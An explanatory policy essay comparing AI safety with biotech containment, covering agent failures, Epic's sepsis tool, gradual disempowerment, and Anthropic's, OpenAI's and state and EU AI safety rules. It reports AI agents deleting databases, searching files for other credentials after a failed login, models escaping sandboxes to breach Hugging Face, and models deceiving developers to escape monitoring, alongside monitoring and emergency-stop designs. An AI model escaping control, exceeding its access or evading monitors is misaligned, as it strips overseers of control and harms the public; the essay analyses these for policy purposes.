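Language models bring subtler problems of this kind. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. One hasty buyer loses a little money, but if most buyers behave this way, sellers have little reason to offer anything good.

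Businesses are already preparing for large numbers of agents. Axios reported that the restaurant booking service Resy has warned it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. An agent that checks for a free table every few seconds is convenient for its owner, but 100,000 of them could overload the service.

Agents that run on the same model can also fail together. A $50 daily limit is a good safeguard for one Muse user. But if an update led the agents of all 2.5 million daily users to fall for the same fake shop on the same day, those users could lose $125 million without any agent exceeding its limit. The calculations of the 1970s had a similar weakness when one cause could defeat several barriers, though here one cause could defeat the same barrier millions of times.

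### Are ordinary security and liability enough?

Many software engineers would say that none of this calls for a new theory of containment, because the failures at Replit and PocketOS were old mistakes. In 1975, the year of Asilomar, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its job requires. Lemkin wrote that his chief technology officer's first rule in 2005 was never to touch the live database. On this view, companies should follow the rules they already have, and the law should make them pay when they don't.

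The law has begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Insurance can cover some other losses. Muse's payment service offers a return guarantee on eligible purchases and free cover for lost or damaged goods. Liability also suits these accidents better than it suited the bentgrass, because the damage from a deleted database doesn't spread by reproducing and money can pay for restoring the data.

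This view seems largely right about the coding cases. Replit's main remedy, keeping live data separate, was decades old. But ordinary practice was developed for human employees, who rarely respond to a failed login by searching every file for another key and usually take longer than nine seconds to do serious damage. It also depends on having someone whose job is security. Most people who connected Muse to their email have no such person and set the permissions themselves.

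Liability works when a victim can trace the loss to someone who behaved badly and can pay for it. This is fairly easy when an agent deletes a database, and harder when it sends a private message to the wrong person, because payment can't undo the disclosure. It is hardest when agents interact. If thousands of agents read the same false rumour about a hotel and cancel their owners' bookings within an hour, each has done what its owner allowed, and the hotel may have nobody to sue.

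## Which AI harms involve neither an escape nor an attacker?

An AI system can do harm in ordinary, permitted use in ways that a stronger sandbox would not prevent. It may pass its tests and then fail in the hospital or office that bought it. It may also work well for each user but still cause harm because so many people use it.

### A hospital tool that passed its tests

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 the software company Epic released a model that calculated a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

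Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the tool against 38,455 stays at their own hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, and the tool missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It also raised 6,971 alerts, most of them false. The share that were right was:

(2,552 − 1,709) ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12%

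Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The tool might have most helped patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, but it flagged only 183 of these patients.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who ordered them could therefore raise the patient's score, and Epic's test could count this as a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed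 the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own definition, but thought the definition was of little use to patients.

Epic could have found this problem without putting anyone at risk, since the Michigan team used old records. Differences between hospitals are harder to allow for. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

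In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It did better than the first version everywhere, but the results still varied.

| Health system | AUC | Score at which the tool caught 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
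|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many more cases. In Cleveland the model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, yet four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis, partly because sepsis was rarer there. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until blood count results arrive. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began before then. The tool's safety therefore depends on who the patients are, how quickly the laboratory works and how nurses respond to alerts, and Epic cannot reproduce all of these conditions in its offices.

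### What engineered crops did to farming

Laboratory barriers also could not prevent some of the largest side effects of engineered crops. In 1996 American farmers began planting soybeans that, like the bentgrass in Oregon, tolerated the weedkiller glyphosate. These soybeans made weeding easier and often cheaper. By 2007 about nine-tenths of American soybeans tolerated a weedkiller, usually glyphosate.

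Each farmer had a good reason to switch, but together they exposed weeds across the country to the same chemical. Suppose that one weed in 100 million happens to be resistant and that a hectare contains a million weeds. A farmer who sprays 100 hectares should expect:

100 × 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 1 resistant weed

The same calculation gives 300,000 resistant weeds over 30 million hectares, roughly the area of American soybeans. A single plant of Palmer amaranth, one of the worst species, can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds. Resistant Palmer amaranth was spreading through Georgia's cotton fields by the mid-2000s, and many farmers there went back to weeding by hand. A farmer gained little from alternating weedkillers if the neighbors didn't, because resistant seed could still spread from their fields.

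The seed and the spray worked as designed. These weeds evolved resistance themselves and did not get it from the crops' engineered gene, so confining that gene perfectly would have made no difference.

The seed industry also became more concentrated. Engineered traits were patented and expensive to get approved, which favoured large companies, and a series of mergers followed. By 2018–20, according to the US Department of Agriculture, Bayer and Corteva accounted for more than half of American retail sales of maize, soybean and cotton seed. The department also found that seed prices for these three crops rose by 463% between 1990 and 2020, while the prices farmers received for crops rose by 56%. Part of the increase paid for better seed, which raised yields and reduced spending on insecticide, but farmers who disliked the price had fewer other suppliers to choose from.

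Many of Asilomar's organisers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000. According to Blue and Hogan, the participants agreed that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because promises of containment had not answered public concerns about the commercial and social effects of engineered food.

### Entry-level jobs

AI could affect junior jobs in much the same way. A company that gives its beginners' routine work to an AI model saves on wages immediately and can still hire experienced staff from competitors. If most companies do this, fewer people get the practice they need, and years later every company may be short of experienced staff. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes this as drawing down the human skills that complex systems depend on.

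Some invented numbers show why a sensible company might stop training people. Suppose that training a beginner costs $60,000 more than the beginner's work is worth, and that the trained worker later brings in an extra $100,000. If half of trained workers leave for a competitor, the company can expect:

0.5 × $100,000 − $60,000 = −$10,000

The company loses money on training beginners, although its industry as a whole would gain $40,000. Beginners' routine work used to cover more of the training cost, but AI can now do some of that work.

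There is some evidence that the first step has begun. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, studied American payroll records from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

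Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. Employers seem mostly to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and their employment grew in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. If AI is responsible, companies are cutting the jobs in which people gain the experience that employers still want.

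But AI may be responsible for only part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses across the economy, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from a Stanford economics institute, cites research finding that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after interest rates rose in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

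These findings can be compatible, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a café instead is absent from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. AI is probably reducing openings for beginners in some occupations, but nobody has yet shown that this will lead to a shortage of experienced workers. AI might even make training cheaper. SIEPR describes a call centre where an AI assistant helped novices and less-skilled staff resolve about 30% more problems an hour, while the most skilled gained nothing.

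### Dependence on a few providers

Customers often have good reasons to choose the same supplier, such as a proven product and staff who already know it. But a mistake by that supplier can then reach all of them at once, as it can with agents that share a model. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending out a faulty update. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

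Epic's sepsis model spread partly because many hospitals already used the company's software. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently and compare them, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Widespread use of similar models could also make people's work more alike. SIEPR cites a study in which scientists who adopted AI published more papers, which may have benefited them individually, but AI adoption reduced the range of topics that scientists studied.

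However, several companies sell comparable general-purpose models, and open-weight models follow within months. A software company may be able to switch models in a few days, whereas a hospital can take years to replace its records system. Dependence is therefore likely to be worst where an AI model is built into a product that the customer cannot easily replace.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour.

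Suppose AI can do most work better and more cheaply than people. A company that insists on human workers and managers loses business to one that does not. As wages shrink, people have less influence as customers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please voters, and if it has automated its police, it has less to fear from protests. Each AI system may be doing what its operator asked, without rebelling or conspiring. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of their society this way, and perhaps lose the means to survive.

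One remedy is to tax AI and give everyone an income. *Position* (2026) proposes introducing a tax on the tokens that models process before governments lose interest in their citizens. But by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, the tax could solve one problem while worsening another, because people would depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them, as in some countries that live on oil. Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the strength of institutions before the money arrives matters a great deal.

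The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that even if wages disappear, people will still own the companies, so the likelier result is that a few people hold most of the power. It also argues that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies, with truthful AI advisers, would be unlikely to compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. Because the process is gradual, people could respond to problems as they appeared.

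*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the scenario from the other direction, for leaving out conflict. The scenario's feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real societies organise, resist and change course. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives.

The point about ownership is a convincing reason to think some people would keep their power, but it gives everyone else little reassurance. Jedlička's objection is strongest while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. If people lose that leverage as AI takes over the work, waiting for clear evidence could be a mistake. But payroll data show no general replacement of human labour so far, so this argument depends mostly on what future systems will be able to do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people could lose some influence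 earlier, if those who defer to AI assistants work faster than those who use their own judgement.

### Will slow adoption give people time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect these changes to take decades. A better AI method has little effect on the economy until somebody builds a useful product with it and organisations change how they work. Electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

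Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment, so most safety work belongs there. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can check the sender and the links. They would rather make society resilient than restrict the development of models. The escapes of 2026 are evidence against the idea that risk begins with deployment, but not against the need for downstream defences.

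The adoption data for 2026 partly support them. SIEPR reports that about 20% of American firms use AI by the Census Bureau's count, most of them narrowly. Only 5% of firms report any effect on employment, split equally between gains and losses. But in a household survey, over 40% of workers said they used AI at work. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more and found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, although probably fewer than 10% of people use it in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Individuals are adopting AI quickly while organisations change slowly. That gives governments some time to deal with effects on the whole economy, but less to protect smaller groups, such as young programmers.

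The sepsis tool is also an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They use it to show why hospitals and other high-stakes users are slow to adopt complex models, whose errors are hard to catch. But according to Wong and colleagues, the first version was a form of logistic regression, one of the older, simpler methods that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with modern AI. Even so, it reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders showed how poorly it worked.

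### Monitoring, liability and shared rules

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that no single agent or event causes a gradual loss of control, so much of the work of managing it has to happen after AI is in use. The same is true of less extreme harms.

Hospitals can test a tool like Epic's on their own patients before relying on it and keep measuring its performance afterwards. Continued measurement is difficult because an alert that leads a doctor to treat someone in time may prevent sepsis, and the records will then show a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that such interventions distort the data used to judge the model. A hospital could therefore replace an effective tool because its successful alerts were counted as errors. One solution is to hide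 some alerts at random and compare the results, but few doctors would want to hide a warning that might save a life.

Liability can give a vendor a reason to test more carefully, though an injured patient must still show that an earlier alert would have changed the outcome. Liability is much weaker against structural effects and harms that arise when many agents interact. For example, no court could determine which farmer's spraying produced a resistant weed, or which employer should have hired a particular graduate.

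Competition policy can address dependence on a few providers. Regulators can block mergers and require software companies to let customers move their data or plug in a competitor's model. They also have to watch the cost of complying with their own rules, since expensive approvals helped large seed companies more than small ones.

When each user gains from a choice that harms the group, a rule has to bind everyone. American regulators set such a rule for crops engineered to make an insect-killing toxin. They required farmers to plant a refuge of ordinary crops nearby, where insects without resistance could survive and mate with the few resistant ones. Farmers lost a little of their harvest, but the toxin stayed useful for longer. In Arizona, this helped keep the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, from becoming resistant. In India, few farmers planted refuges, and the same insect became resistant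 within years. American regulators set no comparable requirement for the first glyphosate-tolerant crops.

A levy on employers that pays for training could do something similar for junior jobs. In the invented example, a subsidy of slightly more than $10,000 per beginner would make training worthwhile for the company, and the industry would gain $40,000. Some of the money would go to companies that would have hired beginners anyway, especially if high interest rates caused much of the recent decline. But the policy would not require proof that AI was to blame, because companies that fear losing trainees to competitors have too little reason to train them either way.

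## How closely do today's AI safety rules follow the containment model?

AI companies used the language of laboratory containment in their safety policies before most AI laws existed. These policies are voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote theirs in 2026. How closely a rule follows the containment model depends largely on when it applies and what happens if the safeguards are too weak. The NIH Guidelines of 1976 applied before an experiment began, and NIH could refuse to let the scientists it funded go ahead.

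### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) divided the worst dangers of AI into two classes. "Deployment risks" come from active use of a model, whether by customers or a malicious employee. "Containment risks" come from merely possessing one, since someone might steal it or it might escape during internal use. Anthropic promised not to release a model without adequate deployment measures or continue training it without adequate containment measures. METR, then called ARC Evals, advised on the policy and sixteen months later made its own case for worrying about models before release.

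Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes that a model causes directly, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company considered broader social effects important but left them out, much as the scientists at Asilomar had done.

A model's AI Safety Level (ASL) determines how strong its safeguards must be. A chess program is at ASL-1 because it obviously can't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to a terrorist. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on its own at a basic level. Its weights need enough protection that criminals are unlikely to steal them and even a government would find the theft expensive. It can be released only if experts try hard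 to get dangerous help from it and fail.

If Anthropic's ability to build stronger models outran its ability to meet these requirements, it would pause. To avoid finding out too late, it planned to test a model each time its effective compute, meaning the computing used in training adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give warning while the model was still at least a factor of six short of the danger. A model that only just passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still have a margin of:

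6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

This is like building a bridge to carry more than its heaviest load, except that an engineer can measure how strong steel is. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that by October 2024 it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a dangerous ability. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step.

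### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its scale loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use, which descend from the four levels of the 1970s.

| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a level | Work with a particular organism | A model, according to its abilities |
| Who decides | The researcher and a local biosafety committee, using national guidance | The company that built the model |
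| How they judge the hazard | The organism's record of infecting people, how it spreads, how ill it makes them and whether a treatment exists | Tests of what the model can do |
| Top level | Level 4, for organisms such as the Ebola virus | None; Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 or above |

Biologists assigned Ebola to level 4 after seeing it kill people, but Anthropic was planning for models that nobody had built, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and promised to define each further level before it was needed.

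A test of a model's abilities is also less conclusive than a history of infections. If a model fails to plan an attack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Anthropic tried to allow for this by counting any ability that somebody could bring out for less than 1% of the cost of training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats a single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

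The scales also differ in who checks the decision. Under the NIH Guidelines, a biosafety committee must include at least two people with no other connection to the institution. These outsiders can object before the work starts, though their presence has not guaranteed good judgement. Anthropic's policy left the decision to the company, which loses money if its model is assigned a high level.

Critics object that the scheme's open-ended scale implies that adequate safeguards exist for any model, however capable, and that the company only has to find them. The biologists of 1975 did not assume this, and ruled some experiments out altogether.

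Anthropic's promise to pause was a partial answer. The company wrote that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, including positive evidence that a model was safe, which was generally impossible to provide at the time. If the breakthroughs never came, Anthropic would have to stop. A scale with no highest level can therefore still limit what gets built, but only while the company keeps its promise.

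### What Anthropic kept and dropped

Anthropic loosened the scheme in several steps. In October 2024 it redefined the ASLs as sets of safeguards rather than categories of model. It also decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level before reaching the one below, because dangerous abilities did not appear in neat groups.

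On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that biological misuse became likely mainly when many people had unguarded access to a model, and that a trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely than theft to give them that access. But an employee who stole the weights could post them online, giving everyone unguarded access.

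The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ended the unconditional promise to pause. The version in force since July (Anthropic, 2026) explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

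The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It gives both for four thresholds:

- AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
- AI that people rely on heavily in sensitive settings and that could sabotage them.
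- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself.

Under the recommendations for the industry, even a company's chief executive should be unable to misuse its models to cause a catastrophe at the last threshold. This is far stricter than the 2025 rule, which did not cover sophisticated insiders. But Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans are mostly goals, such as keeping and analysing records of all its important AI development work.

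Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards that future models will need because it found such lists too rigid. It now expects a developer to make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, though it still uses the ASL names for safeguards already in place. An argument can cover things that a checklist would miss, but the standard is easier to relax because reasonable people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. NIH, by contrast, could reject chi-1776 if too many cells survived a test.

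In return, Anthropic publishes more. Every three to six months, it must issue a risk report that covers some models used only by its staff, including any that carry out large-scale research without supervision. If Anthropic concludes that such a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy now focuses more on internal use than it did in 2023, although Anthropic promises less.

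Anthropic must send a risk report to outside reviewers in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut a lot from the public version. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, asks for a review. The trust gained that power in version 3.2 of the rules, in April. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 narrowed internal access to the unredacted reports from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

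Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are racing closely and at least one is careless, which is when a promise would matter most. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that Anthropic may still choose to pause.

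The collective action argument is serious because a pause by Anthropic alone would not remove a competitor's model from the market. But every other developer can make the same argument. Anthropic saw this danger in 2023, when it wrote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable from its own. Under its current policy, a comparison with competitors can be a major factor in a decision to go ahead if the board and the trust approve.

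### OpenAI's barriers move upstream

OpenAI's rules moved in a different direction in 2026, after its models had escaped. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had set two thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. A model at the "High" threshold for hacking could, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had to protect such a model's weights during development, but most safeguards against misuse had to be ready only before release.

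A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It needed safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI meant to release it. Under the framework, staff had to "halt further development" until they had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is close to the logic of 1975, because the danger comes from the work itself. The halt was weaker than it sounds because staff only had to specify the safeguards to lift it, although elsewhere the framework required the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently.

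The framework also warned of the kind of failure that followed, stating that a model able to act alone for long periods and get around sandboxes or monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". For a model rated High in hacking, it required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". It was unclear whether that phrase covered a test involving thousands of agents.

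Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company that matches containment to the estimated risk will choose weak barriers if its estimate is too low. The biologists of the 1970s guarded against this by starting with strict containment and relaxing it later.

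In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and made monitoring compulsory in its most capable training runs. Small programs now check every token a model produces, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The checks add about 20% to the computing needed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI would not pass the added cost directly to customers.

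Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, because of its hacking ability. By November, OpenAI had given both of its GPT-6.2 models the same rating, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI has released models at this level with extra safeguards, so even its highest rating doesn't rule out selling a model. Biologists work with the most dangerous organisms in level 4 laboratories, but they don't give the public access to the organisms.

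OpenAI went further on 28 September, during its second pause in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of the most advanced reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that operators of nuclear plants already write to show that a particular activity is safe enough. OpenAI called this ideal an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

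OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a three-stage system in which a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Monitoring of everything the model does, and an automatic pause if it gets online |
| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Earlier tests of the model's behaviour and of whether monitors notice unsafe actions |
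| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Further tests, a review of alerts from internal use, and testing by outsiders |

This closely resembles the EU's step-by-step principle for engineered crops, with the sandbox as the greenhouse and the staff as the first small plot. OpenAI has delayed several models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra, according to EconoTimes. But OpenAI reviews its own models, and it decided for itself when to widen the release of Dots.

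The research stage also has an emergency stop that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It also stops the most advanced research models if the control system itself fails, which is a sensible design because a broken safeguard then causes a delay rather than an escape. Someone or something still has to notice the problem. If the monitors took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI aimed for in August, the total time would be:

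30 × 60 + 35 = 1,835 seconds

Detection would take about 98% of that time. A response this fast could still have cut short the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted for days.

OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will assess the company's models and monitoring from a secure space on its premises. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Because OpenAI invited the assessors, they are less independent than government inspectors would be.

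### Which event triggers each law?

Some legal duties begin when a company sells a model, and others when it trains a large enough model, earns enough money or has an accident. A law's trigger determines whether it would have applied to the escapes of 2026.

| Law | Main trigger | Effect before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Putting a model on the EU market | Exempts most research, testing and development, but companies must report very large models early |
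| California's SB 53 | Being a large developer, releasing a model or having a serious incident | The developer's published safety framework must cover internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Follows California's approach |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Being a large developer | Yearly outside audits from 2028, with or without a release |

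The EU's AI Act is furthest from the containment model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before an AI model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. That exception probably does not cover an agent that escapes by accident, since the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The Act is mainly a product safety law, and it has no equivalent of the EU's directive on the contained use of engineered microbes.

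The exemption is less complete for the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that it will. Suppose that a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second. It reaches the threshold after:

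10²⁵ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

The Commission could therefore learn about a model months before customers do. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development as well as its use, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for development. According to one of the Act's recitals, which guide how courts read it, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses its best model only for internal research could cite this recital to argue that it is exempt.

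The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, partly fills the gap. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, within five days. OpenAI's framework for meeting these rules, published in May 2026, covers models it has released and "in some cases" models in internal use that might get around oversight. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall could not retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded.

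California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, how they secure unreleased weights, and how they manage the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

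SB 53 therefore applies before release, but it lets the company choose the barriers. NIH told a researcher to use specific ones, such as a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host, whereas California requires a developer to describe its own precautions and follow them, so a developer with a weak framework could comply in full. No state official has to approve a training run, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

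The law's incident reporting is also weak. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is somewhat wider than Booth's summary suggests. It includes a loss of control that injures one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to produce it. The break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether they qualified would depend on arguments about deception and future risk. A rule like the one for pathogen releases in American laboratories would have covered them much more clearly.

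When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on much older laws. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's law against unfair business practices and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisances. A public nuisance is an activity that unreasonably harms or endangers the community, such as polluting a river. A factory can create one without having sold anything, so the idea fits harm done during testing quite well.

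California alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed sandbox and broke its own internal policies. It also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. A court has yet to decide these allegations. If they succeed, a voluntary policy will have had legal force, because a company that advertises its safeguards can be liable for not having them. Companies might respond by promising less.

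The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban applied only to release, so a company could still have trained such a model and used it internally. The final law drops the ban and mostly follows California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

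Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A yearly audit suits internal use better than a pre-release check because it happens even if a company doesn't release its best model that year. But much can change between audits. OpenAI's two pauses in training and its first Critical rating all came within a three-month period in 2026.

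### Should governments be able to block training?

Dario Amodei proposed going much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants the United States to require risk assessments and outside testing from the leading AI companies, place evaluators inside them, and give the government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

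The power to block training would bring AI closer to the biologists' system than any rule now in force does. It resembles the written consent that the EU requires for the most hazardous contained work with engineered microbes. It would also address Anthropic's stated reason for giving up its promise to pause, because a government can stop all the companies under its authority at once.

OpenAI supports part of this. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, called for stronger public bodies to test models before deployment, support for independent assessments, and government measures to help safety keep pace with capabilities. OpenAI had not yet published detailed proposals on pacing. It already has embedded assessors, a voluntary version of what Amodei wants the law to require, but they cannot order the company to stop.

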